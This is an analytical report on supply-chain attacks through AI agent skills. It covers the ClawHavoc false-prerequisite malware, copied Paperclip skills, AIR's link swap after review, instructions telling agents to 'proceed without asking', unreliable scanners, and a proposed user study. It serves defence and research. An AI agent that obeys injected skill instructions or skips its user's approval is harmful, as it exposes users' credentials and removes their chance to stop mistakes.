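All of these numbers come from a commercial scanner made by Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, and no outsider has evaluated it. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict. The broad result, that powerful skills greatly outnumber malicious ones, could hold despite a good deal of such error, but the exact percentages are less certain.

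### Skills that tell the agent not to ask

An instruction to skip consent removes a chance for the user to stop a mistake, even though it gives the agent no new tool or account. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, looked for such instructions in 1,527,281 different English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. They call an instruction "loosening" if it reduces human control over the agent, for example by telling it to publish without confirmation or to skip a safety check. A "tightening" instruction adds or preserves human control, as in "wait for explicit approval before deploying".

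Keyword search alone can't separate instructions that loosen control from those that tighten it. "Push without confirmation" loosens control under the heading "Workflow" but tightens it under "Never". Sanko and Tian therefore used 36 phrase patterns only to collect candidates, which gave them 1.37 million sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code. They labelled 2,097 of these by hand, and a language model independently labelled 1,000 of those as a second coder. They then trained a classifier to label the rest. Its labels matched the final human labels for 80% of the 400 passages held back for testing.

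In the hand-labelled sample, weighted to represent the different kinds of phrase, 13.3% of the candidate passages loosened control and 36.4% tightened it. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, and the rest only in certain situations, such as automated tests. The classifier flagged at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of all the skills, or roughly 88,000. The true number is probably higher, because a check on randomly chosen skills suggested that the phrase patterns catch only about a third of loosening instructions, though the margin of error is wide (14% to 75%).

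Instructions that loosen oversight are more common in skills that can do more to the machine. Sanko and Tian compared skills that were similar in length and in the amount of language about oversight. The odds of finding a loosening instruction were 1.8 times as high if the skill ran shell code or installed packages, 1.7 times if it used `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), and 1.3 times if it piped a download straight into a shell. Odds 1.8 times as high would raise a 10% probability to about 17%. The riskier skills didn't compensate with more tightening, and those that installed packages had markedly less of it. Skills that write to a shared code repository were an exception, with twice the odds of a tightening instruction.

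Part of this pattern may follow from the definition of a loosening instruction. A third of these instructions are "permission flags", such as the `-y` in `npx -y`, which answers yes in advance to a package tool's question. A skill that installs packages has more occasions to use such a flag, and the flag doesn't tell the agent to stop consulting its user. The results for `sudo` and piped downloads are also weaker than those for shell code. In the hand-labelled sample, which had only about forty passages from each group, they didn't point in the same direction.

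Sanko and Tian studied the instructions in skills, not how agents respond to them. An agent may ignore an instruction to skip approval, and some approval prompts come from the program that runs the agent, so a sentence in SKILL.md doesn't turn them off. Other checks exist only because an instruction requires them, so another instruction can cancel them. If the owner has told her agent in writing to confirm every change to her books, the line "proceed without asking the user" in invoice-fetch directly conflicts with her instruction.

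Sanko and Tian regard loosening as a convenience and not an attack, which fits most of their examples. Someone who runs tests on a disposable machine has good reason to suppress the agent's questions. But in families of near-identical skills, about 93% of the edited versions kept the oversight instructions of the earliest one unchanged, so an instruction that was sensible for its author can reach a laptop with real accounts on it. Sanko and Tian recommend adding a condition, such as skipping the question only in automated tests, which would keep most of the convenience while limiting where the instruction applies. They also found 12,484 skills, 0.82% of the total, that combine loosening with `sudo`, destructive commands or piped downloads. These seem the most urgent to fix.

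### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

*Agent Skills in the Wild* uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. Its main example is the GIF converter that installed ransomware. The user approved image conversion, but the approval also covered everything else in the folder. The gap can exist even when a skill's author is honest. The study lists negligent developers and attackers who take over an honest skill among those who can exploit it. Its hypothetical example of excessive permissions is a skill that fixes formatting errors in code but requests read and write access to the whole disk.

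The study describes an approved skill as having lasting permission to read files, write files, download code and open connections "without further prompts". This is too general, since in Claude Code, for example, further prompts depend on the user's settings. The study examined 31,132 skills but didn't ask any users what they thought they had approved. Its evidence therefore covers what skills contain, while its account of what users think they approved is a plausible assumption.

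A method called behavioral integrity verification measures a related gap, between a skill's description and its contents. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* presents it for a general audience, and Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, give the details. Unit 42 is the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, where all three work. The method sorts behavior into 29 capabilities, such as reading a credential, deleting a file or making a web request. For each skill *s*, it collects the declared capabilities *D(s)* from the description and other metadata, and the actual capabilities *A(s)* from the code and instructions. Fixed rules and a language model do the extraction together, and the model has to quote a passage for each capability it claims to find. The method then compares the two sets:

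Undeclared capabilities: U(s) = A(s) \ D(s)

Unused declarations: O(s) = D(s) \ A(s)

The backslash means "without", so U(s) contains whatever the skill does but doesn't declare. Suppose the description of invoice-fetch mentions reading the accounting key, contacting the service and sending email, but its script reads the key, contacts the service and deletes last month's report from the laptop. Deleting a file is an undeclared capability, and sending email is an unused declaration.

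Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found 250,706 mismatches. At least 80.0% of the skills had one, or 91.0% if we include mismatches that didn't fit any of their groups. Undeclared capabilities made up 135,187 of the mismatches (54%). The rest were unused declarations, which may confuse a user but don't show that the skill does anything in secret.

A match between a skill's declared access and what its code does doesn't show that the authority is appropriate, either. If the formatting skill declares that it reads and writes the whole disk, and its code does so, the method reports no mismatch, even though the skill doesn't need that access. The comparison can show that a description is incomplete, but the user still has to compare the access with her task.

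### Careless documentation or bad intent?

Most mismatches probably come from careless developers. Unit 42 classified 163,754 mismatches by cause and attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The most common cause was faulty documentation. *Agent Skills in the Wild* also suggests that carelessness is more common than malice. It flagged 26.1% of its skills for at least one dangerous pattern, but about half of these had only low-severity patterns, such as dependencies without a fixed version. When the researchers reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

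The split between 81.1% and 18.9% is less informative than it looks, because nobody checked the intent labels by hand. Two people reviewed 150 mismatches, and where both reached a decision, the evidence supported the claim that the skill had the capability in at least 87.7% of cases. But they didn't judge why the skill's author hadn't declared it.

Fixed rules also produced nearly half of the intent labels. One rule treats any undeclared instruction that tries to control the agent as hijacking, which largely explains why Unit 42 calls 96% of that category adversarial. Another attributes low-risk unused declarations to harmless causes. A third labels a credential combined with an outbound connection as credential theft, and the analysis doesn't record where the connection goes. If the author of invoice-fetch forgot to mention the key in the description, this rule could therefore label a harmless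 skill as credential theft.

This problem also affects the estimate of how many skills need a security review. Wu and colleagues put 5.0% of the registry, or 2,490 skills, in the most serious group because the classifier predicted a multi-step attack, such as reading a secret and then sending it out. Another 16.8% need a closer look, and 57.9% need only better documentation. (Unit 42's article gives 72.5% for the last group, which can't be right because the three groups would then total 94% of the registry, while the same article finds mismatches in only 80%.) The researchers describe the flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks.

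Some mismatches between the capabilities a skill declares and what its code does expose an attack. Wu and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that declared only file access. One line in a long script contained scrambled code that, once decoded, tried every 30 seconds to give a remote computer control of the user's machine. Two language models read the skill and judged it safe, one reasoning that the skill's functions needed the code, but the mismatch with the declared capabilities revealed the attack.

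A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a skill's author is malicious. Refusing every skill that has one would rule out at least four fifths of OpenClaw's registry, including skills by most of its honest authors. But a mismatch caused by carelessness can still be dangerous. If invoice-fetch has write access to three firms' books, the agent can damage those books whether the author hid that access or forgot to mention it, and a hidden instruction in a PDF can exploit a careless author's skill as easily as a malicious author's.

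The owner of the accounting key can replace her full-access key with a read-only key for one firm, if the service offers one, and see whether invoice-fetch still works. She can do this without knowing the author's motives. Nobody can alter an invoice with the narrower key, whether by mistake or on purpose, although a thief could still read that firm's invoices.

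## Can popularity, a familiar name or a clean security scan be trusted?

A narrower key limits the damage a skill can do, but the owner still has to choose between invoice-fetch and the other accounting skills in the registry. She probably won't read their code. The registry's page shows quicker trust cues, which are features that people use as signs of safety. These include a high install count, a company's name and a "Pass" from a scanner (a tool that inspects a skill and reports whether it looks dangerous). Malicious skills have had each of these cues during 2026.

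### ClawHavoc: a good manual and a false prerequisite

At the start of February 2026, someone searching ClawHub for a way to summarise YouTube videos might have found youtube-summarize-pro, which had a professional-looking page. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, describes skills with 500 to 700 lines of documentation on their functions, integrations and typical uses. Antiy CERT suspects that the attackers generated this text with AI. If they did, a long manual is little evidence that much effort went into a skill.

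The "Prerequisites" section of the page had instructions to install a helper program called openclaw-agent first. It linked Windows users to a password-protected archive on GitHub and Mac users to a web page with a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. The helper was the malware, and the skill didn't need it.

On a Mac, the command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi (2026), the security company that named the campaign ClawHavoc, the malware takes the passwords in the Mac's keychain, saved browser data, personal files, the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro analysed a variant separately and found that it also takes data from Apple Notes and the KeePass password manager. Antiy CERT reports that the malware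 also opened a window asking for the user's system password. Legitimate installers ask for this password too, so someone who thought she was installing a helper program had little reason to stop there.

Antiy CERT thinks the trick worked because AI tool users are used to setting up complicated dependencies and no longer question a request for one more. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the malware and its documentation, not from the people who installed it. The best clue was probably that a program named after OpenClaw came from a GitHub account with no visible connection to OpenClaw.

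### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Koi's first audit of ClawHub found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which belonged to the ClawHavoc campaign and used false prerequisites. The other six included a weather skill that sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

Other researchers reached very different totals within days. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious open-source software, counted two waves of uploads. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* summarises the scan by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

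| Source | What it counted | Period in 2026 | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Skills available on ClawHub | Around 1 February | 341 of 2,857 |
| Koi, update | Running total as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills | Up to 16 February | 824 |
| Antiy CERT | Packages in ClawHub's history | Up to 5 February | 1,184 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Skills in two waves of uploads | 27 January to 2 February | 28, then 386 |
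| Snyk | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, confirmed as malicious | Early February | 76 of 3,984 |

Antiy CERT's total is the highest partly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. The registry grew rapidly in the two weeks before Koi's update. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled, but relative to the registry's size it fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. This comparison is rough because a running total can include skills that are no longer available.

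The totals depend on definitions as much as on dates. Snyk confirmed that 76 of the skills it scanned (1.9%) were malicious, but found at least one critical security issue in 534 (13.4%), and a critical issue may only be a careless mistake. A headline could use either percentage. None of the totals is a count of victims. The closest figure comes from Antiy CERT, which found that 60 malicious packages from one uploader were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them.

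### Install counts and stars

In July 2026 an attacker used copies of legitimate skills to build a high install count on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records. On 2 July the attacker copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai). The copied skills appeared on skills.sh three days later, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed the copies' setup instructions so that an agent following them would download and run a program that collected passwords, keys and .env files.

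That same day, the leading skill ranked eighth on the site's trending list. By the start of August, the install counters for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs then reported the skills to Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and to GitHub, and both companies removed them within 12 hours.

The 1.7 million figure counts installs, not users. One person can install a skill several times, and the total combines several skills from one repository, some of which referred the agent to one another. Nobody knows how many people lost credentials. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, so most of the later total probably came after the skills had turned malicious, and the rising count made them look safer for three weeks.

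Someone may also have inflated the install counts. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, which is a lot for a three-day-old copy, though Zenity Labs doesn't examine whether this happened. Orca Security tested a prominent skills marketplace, which it didn't name, and found that anyone could raise a skill's install count without installing the skill. Its researchers raised the count of their own test skill to several thousand, and real users then installed it.

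Even an accurate count shows only that other people installed the skill, and most of them may have relied on the count too. The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, where other people identified the first as malicious in under two hours and the second within an hour. PyPI is older, and security companies watch it closely. The skills trended for three weeks without anyone warning about them, so their popularity had brought them very little scrutiny.

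Popularity is some evidence that a skill is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanner flagged suspicious downloads in skills on ClawHub but found none in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. A skill that has been widely used for a year, from a publisher with other well-known work, has had more chances to be caught than one that became popular last week. But the popularity figure on a skill's page doesn't distinguish between the two.

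GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, belong to a whole repository, so a new skill added to a popular repository appears with stars that people gave to something else. The security firm AIR used this in its June 2026 demonstration, in which a harmless-looking skill passed review before its linked instructions changed. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted a skill called brand-landingpage to a repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to read the files.

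### A familiar name

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Koi found 29 ClawHavoc skills named after the registry. Most added a random suffix, as in "clawhub-6yr3b", a few misspelled the name, as in "clawhubb", and one used the exact name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill called "clawhub" that posed as the official tool for managing skills. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but a variant was still available and had nearly 100 installs. A careful reader would have noticed something odd about most of the 29 names, but not about "clawhub".

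TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks.

A familiar name can also hide a change after installation. On the marketplace Orca Security tested, installing a skill replaced any installed skill of the same name without warning, even one by a different author. If the owner already had a legitimate invoice-fetch, installing a stranger's invoice-fetch would have overwritten it, and she would have seen the same name in her list as before.

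A familiar name can also mislead an automatic scan. AIR's skill offered to build landing pages with Stitch, Google's design tool, and sent agents to stitch-design.ai for setup instructions. AIR controlled that address, while Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an April scan report on a skill with the same name and link, rates the skill "SAFE" and describes stitch-design.ai as "the vendor's domain". The listing appears under another publisher, so it may be a copy of AIR's skill. The scan detected the download and identified it correctly, but classified it as a standard setup procedure because the address looked like Google's.

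A name is useful when the user can trace it to its owner. If her accounting service publishes its own skill, she can follow the link from the service's website, which she already uses. Searching the registry for the service's name only finds skills whose authors chose to include that name, and those authors may have no connection to the service.

### An approval covers one version

AIR replaced the genuine documentation behind its link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which is how the firm counted the agents it had reached.

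AIR puts the number of agents at roughly 26,000, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and AIR had a commercial reason to report a large one because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time. Li, Wu and colleagues also overstate the result when they say the researchers gained control of the agents. AIR claims that it could have taken control, but it collected only email addresses. The demonstration would work the same way with 500 agents because it depends on the order of events, not the number of victims.

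A reviewer or scanner examines a skill as it is on one day. The Paperclip copies were harmless when skills.sh first listed them, and a scan on 5 July could have correctly found nothing wrong. The marketplace Orca Security tested scanned a skill when it was first listed and again only when it passed a popularity threshold, and the page showed the old result in between. Orca Security's researchers added malicious instructions to their test skill immediately after its first scan, so users who installed it saw the clean result for the earlier version.

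Updates can also undo a careful choice. That marketplace's update command replaced every installed skill with its latest version at once, and users couldn't review the changes or keep one skill at an older version. If the owner's tools let her keep invoice-fetch at the version she checked, she avoids this problem. Keeping the same version would not have helped anyone against AIR, though, because the skill's own files never changed.

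Users can sometimes check whether a skill has changed since its security scan. Scan reports on skills.sh are dated, and GitHub shows when the files last changed. If the scan is from April and the files last changed in July, the scan did not cover the current version. Web pages that a skill links to usually don't show a history of changes.

### How scanners work

Rule-based scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, similarly checks for known malware by running the files through about seventy antivirus engines and looking up the reputation of web addresses. These checks are fast and consistent, but they don't account for a sentence's purpose, so they can flag a warning against a dangerous command as if it were the command itself. They can also miss harmful instructions written in ordinary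 English, such as the upload step in the spreadsheet skill from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*.

A language model can read those instructions and assess whether summarizing a spreadsheet requires an upload. Some tools combine rules with a model, including the one Wu and colleagues use to compare declared and actual capabilities. But a model may accept a plausible explanation, as one did for the scrambled code in Wu and colleagues' presentation skill. Its answer can also change from one run to the next.

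A sandbox check runs the skill in a closed environment, as Liu and colleagues did with their decoy keys. It can show a theft directly, but only if the theft happens during the run. In AIR's case, a sandbox check before the change would have found nothing, because the link still led to genuine documentation.

People who try to get a malicious skill past scanners and reviewers often can. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh a few weeks before AIR's demonstration.

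Attackers can also get past scanners with little effort. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that users could download. Two of them, published in May, used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's automated check gave one a "Pass". Another, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokers but directed users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The harm was in its advice, and it contained no password-stealing code for an antivirus engine to find.

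### How often scanners disagree

ClawHub shows results from several security scanners, which usually flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills, nearly everything on the registry on 31 May 2026. They were VirusTotal, SkillSpector (NVIDIA's tool for judging whether a skill's instructions and capabilities are risky) and a rule-based scanner. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, which is only slightly more overlap than chance would produce.

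The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. A skill may carry known malware even though its instructions look ordinary, or have worrying instructions but contain no code. ClawScan, which uses a language model to combine the scanners' results with other information, rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 6.8% of the malicious ones, compared with 72.8% of the malicious ones for VirusTotal.

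These percentages don't show which scanner is right. ClawScan received the three scanners' results before it gave its verdict, so a high share for VirusTotal among the malicious skills may partly mean that ClawScan relied on VirusTotal. The data has no human labels. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, acknowledge this and plan to add human judgements later. The low agreement between the three scanners is a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on ClawScan's verdicts.

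Two reports on the same skill show the kind of disagreement a user might see. On 17 May 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *domain-expired-opportunity-finder* (2026) rated a skill for finding expired web addresses "Fail", with high risk. On the same day, Snyk's *domain-expired-opportunity-finder* (2026) rated it "Warn", with medium risk. Both mention that the skill reads old web pages, which could contain hidden instructions. Only Gen Agent Trust Hub's report mentions a programming mistake that could let a specially written list of addresses run as code. Neither report accuses the skill's author of anything.

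The overall failure rate also depends heavily on the scanner. CraftedSignal (2026), a security news feed, reports failure rates from 3.79% to 41.93% in an analysis of 238,180 skills, apparently the one in *Context Matters*. With a gap that large, at least one scanner is raising many false alarms or missing many real problems, or the scanners use different criteria for failure.

Some false alarms disappear when a reviewer looks at the repository around the skill, as *Context Matters* does. A command that downloads a helper program looks alarming in SKILL.md, but less so if the repository belongs to the company that makes the helper. The surrounding files can also reveal a threat that the skill's own files don't. In the Paperclip copies, malicious code entered the repository on 6 July, five days before the attacker changed the skills' instructions. But context can also mislead, as the 36,000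 stars on the repository around AIR's skill did. Context helps most when the reviewer checks who owns the repository and what its code does, which takes much longer than reading a badge.

### How accurate are scanners?

To measure errors, researchers need skills whose true nature they already know. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones and tested 12 detection tools on them. They had found 703 of the malicious skills in public registries and on sharing sites. These were very alike: 81% came from two accounts, and most used a false prerequisite of the ClawHavoc kind. The researchers therefore generated another 3,214 by inserting known kinds of attack into harmless skills. They kept a generated skill only if a real agent, running it in a sandbox, carried out the attack. (The remaining 27 came from existing tests for scanners.)

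The best of the tools made specifically for skills reached an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 combines recall, the share of malicious skills that a tool catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The strongest detector caught 98.4% of attacks placed in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions to the agent. Tools borrowed from other fields did even worse. One flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills, so an alarm from it is almost no evidence that a skill is malicious.

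VirusTotal's recall changed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills were in the test. It was among the best tools on skills found in public, but near the bottom on the full set. Antivirus engines probably recognised the ClawHavoc malware because their makers had already seen it. Guo and colleagues conclude that tests on publicly found skills are misleading, which seems right for comparing tools. But a scanner that recognises an earlier campaign does protect users from that campaign's skills still in circulation, though perhaps not from the next campaign.

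An F1 score of 88.6% sounds reassuring until we account for how rare malicious skills are. Guo and colleagues tested about equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only 1.9% of theirs as malicious. Suppose that the best tool's precision and recall are both 88.6%, one of many combinations that give this score. It would then raise false alarms on about 11% of benign skills. In a registry where 1.9% of skills are malicious:

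P(malicious given alarm) = 0.886 × 0.019 / (0.886 × 0.019 + 0.112 × 0.981) ≈ 13%

P(malicious given no alarm) = 0.114 × 0.019 / (0.114 × 0.019 + 0.888 × 0.981) ≈ 0.25%

About seven in eight alarms would be false. A clean result would still lower the chance that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 400. This is the optimistic case, because it assumes the best tool in the test, attacks like those in the benchmark and a skill that hasn't changed since the scan. A clean result loses most of its value if an attacker tries several versions and publishes one that passes.

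### What "no finding" and "suspicious" justify

If a scanner finds nothing in invoice-fetch, the owner knows only that one tool didn't find what it looks for in the files it received that day. That is a reason to keep considering the skill, but not to give it a full-access key, because the scan didn't examine her accounts and may not have followed the skill's links. Clean results from several scanners add more if the scanners work in different ways, since three rule-based scanners could all miss the same sentence.

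A "suspicious" rating is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. ClawScan gives this rating to about 38% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data, so a user who refused them all would lose more than a third of the registry. Many of these ratings are based on how much a skill could do. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advice and say they often indicate a large potential for damage rather than abuse.

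The reason for a rating is therefore more useful than the rating itself. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend*, a security report on another skill that builds landing pages with Stitch, calls the skill coherent but warns that it lets the agent install software and use a key before the user has clearly approved. The report recommends making the agent ask first, installing a fixed version for the current project only, and keeping the key out of the chat. Another ClawHub review lists what would make the skill "clearly benign", including a declared key and a trusted source for the software, both of which a user can check. The warning in *Brand Frontend* also covers installing the Stitch software, the same step that AIR used in its demonstration and that Gen Agent Trust Hub considered standard.

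A "malicious" verdict is enough reason for the owner to refuse a skill. ClawScan gave that verdict to only 206 skills, about 0.3%. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, but she doesn't need to find out which. If she refuses a harmless accounting skill by mistake, she can pick another one or download her eleven invoices by hand.

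## How can the quality of a person's judgement be measured?

The owner loses very little if she refuses one harmless skill by mistake. Refusing every skill would keep malicious ones off her laptop, but it would also make the registry useless to her. A test that counted only the malicious skills she rejected would still give her a perfect score, even if she refused each one without looking at the screen.

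A fair test of a person's judgement includes both harmful and benign skills, and counts how many of each she rejects. Signal detection theory turns the two counts into separate measures of how well she tells harmful skills from benign ones and how readily she rejects skills in general. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among its other uses.

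### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's hit rate, H, is the share of malicious skills she rejects, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of benign skills she rejects.

The theory assumes that every skill arouses some suspicion in her, and that she rejects it if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Malicious skills arouse more suspicion on average, but an honest skill with a clumsy installer can look worse than a malicious skill with a polished one. Lowering her threshold raises both H and F without making her any better at telling malicious skills from honest ones.

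The function z makes it possible to separate her ability from her threshold. It converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is the point with the proportion p of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The two measures are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

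c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that malicious and benign skills arouse, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d' of 0 can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. At 0 she leans neither way, a negative value means that she rejects readily, and a positive value means that she installs readily. (Some researchers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

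When someone starts missing attacks, it matters whether their sensitivity or their threshold has changed. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because the inspectors' threshold changes, and remedies based on this finding would fail if the problem were declining sensitivity.

### Two reviewers and forty skills

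Suppose two reviewers each judge 20 malicious and 20 benign skills. The last column shows someone who rejects everything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills rejected | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Benign skills rejected | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.28 | Infinite |
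| z(F) | −0.52 | 0.52 | Infinite |
| d' | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0 by convention |
| c | 0 | −0.90 | Strongly negative |

Reviewer B rejects four more malicious skills than reviewer A but is worse at telling malicious skills from benign ones. Given her d', if A lowered her threshold until she also rejected 18 malicious skills, she would reject about 12 benign ones, while B rejects 14.

For someone who rejects everything, the formulas give infinity minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers then set d' to 0. Another common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of skills of each kind, before calculating. This also gives a d' of 0, with a c of about −2.

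A higher d' doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. In a registry of 1,000 skills with 19 malicious ones, roughly the share that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed, A would stop 13 attacks and reject 294 harmless skills. B would stop 17 and reject 687, which is about a hundred more harmless skills rejected for each additional attack stopped. If finding a replacement takes the owner a minute, and a stolen accounting key would take up a week of her time, she should probably imitate B. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) similarly conclude in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that interventions against phishing have a greater net benefit if they reduce response bias than if they increase sensitivity.

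Forty skills are also too few to rank these two reviewers by ability. By the usual approximation, the standard error of each d' is between 0.4 and 0.5, so a difference of 0.29 could easily be due to chance. The difference in c is nearly three standard errors, so we can be fairly confident that B rejects skills more readily, but not that B is worse at spotting attacks.

The formula for d' also assumes that suspicion varies as widely among malicious skills as among benign ones. *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing* (2018) treats this as an open question for phishing emails, and it is just as open for skills. Confidence ratings can settle the question, unlike yes-or-no answers, because each step on the rating scale acts as a separate threshold with its own H and F.

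### A direct test of the invoice decision

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on whether people can judge a third-party skill that their agent wants to install. The design proposed below borrows from research on phishing emails and other detection tasks.

Participants get a laptop with an agent and access to a fictional firm's accounting service, and are asked to report last month's invoice total. *Moving towards security and privacy experiments for the real world* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016) summarises five principles for such studies, the first of which is to give participants a primary task. The invitation mentions office work with AI agents but not security. During the task, the agent proposes installing the invoice-fetch skill. Participants can refuse and download the eleven invoices by hand, which takes several minutes. Without that alternative, refusing would mean failing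 the task, and nearly everyone would probably install the skill.

Benign and suspicious versions of a skill should match in everything except the detail that makes one of them dangerous. They need the same description, similar length and the same correct total at the end. *Email fraud*, a study of who falls for scam emails, offers a model. It paired phishing and legitimate messages by type of company and request where possible. In a pilot, 30 people rated the emails to make sure they covered a good range of apparent legitimacy.

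Each of the three signs (a download, a new dependency and access to environment variables) should be present in half the versions, independently of the other two. That gives eight combinations, or sixteen versions if each combination has a benign and a malicious form. If all the malicious versions contained downloads and none of the benign ones did, a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting every skill that contains `curl`, a rule that would fail in a real registry. In the balanced design, the participant has to notice where a downloaded file comes from.

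In the four combinations without access to environment variables, the skill can't log in to the accounting service in the usual way, so it could work from a file that the participant exports. The malicious version with none of the three signs could contain an instruction to add a stranger as a hidden recipient when emailing the total. This version would show whether people who have learned the three signs treat their absence as proof of safety.

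Tests built from real examples usually lack this balance. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails, the same numbers as in the example above, and took them all from real sources. But only one of the forty had a suspicious email domain, so researchers can learn little from the test about how people use that sign. Invented skills are less realistic, but they let researchers estimate the effect of each sign separately.

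The agent's own message can also influence the decision. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the design). People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation stayed close to the unassisted group.

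The study had ten trials in each phase, so it could have missed a modest change in sensitivity, and because it used word puzzles, the size of the shift may not carry over to skills. The result is still a good reason to keep the agent's wording the same in every version of the invoice test. If the agent said "I found a skill that can do this" in half the sessions and "I recommend this skill" in the other half, the researchers would partly be measuring the effect of the recommendation.

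The test should record five things:

- **The decision.** It provides H and F.
- **The reason, in the participant's own words.** Someone may reject a malicious skill because she dislikes its name, or because it installs an ordinary PDF package. An open question after the decision can reveal this, while a checklist of signs would teach her what to look for.
- **Confidence, on a scale of perhaps six steps.** Besides testing the assumption about equal variation, it shows whether people are aware of their mistakes.
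- **Time.** A quick approval suggests that the participant didn't read much, but a slow one could mean either care or confusion.
- **Later action.** A participant who installs the skill and then replaces the key with a read-only one has protected herself better than her first click suggests.

### What is the right answer for an excessive skill?

Calculating H and F requires sorting the skills into two categories, and the honest invoice-fetch skill that asks for a full-access key doesn't fit well into either. It isn't malicious, but approving it as it stands would be a poor decision.

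Even specialists disagree about which skills are malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, which defines a malicious skill as one designed to compromise its user, re-checked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed about only 95. It reclassified 34 as benign, meaning that they had a legitimate purpose and no identified harmful behaviour. It classified the other 28 as either risky, because they had a legitimate purpose but could do damage, or suspicious, because a reviewer couldn't determine their intent. Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions, because Liu and colleagues relied on what a skill did when they ran it, while the re-check required evidence of intent.

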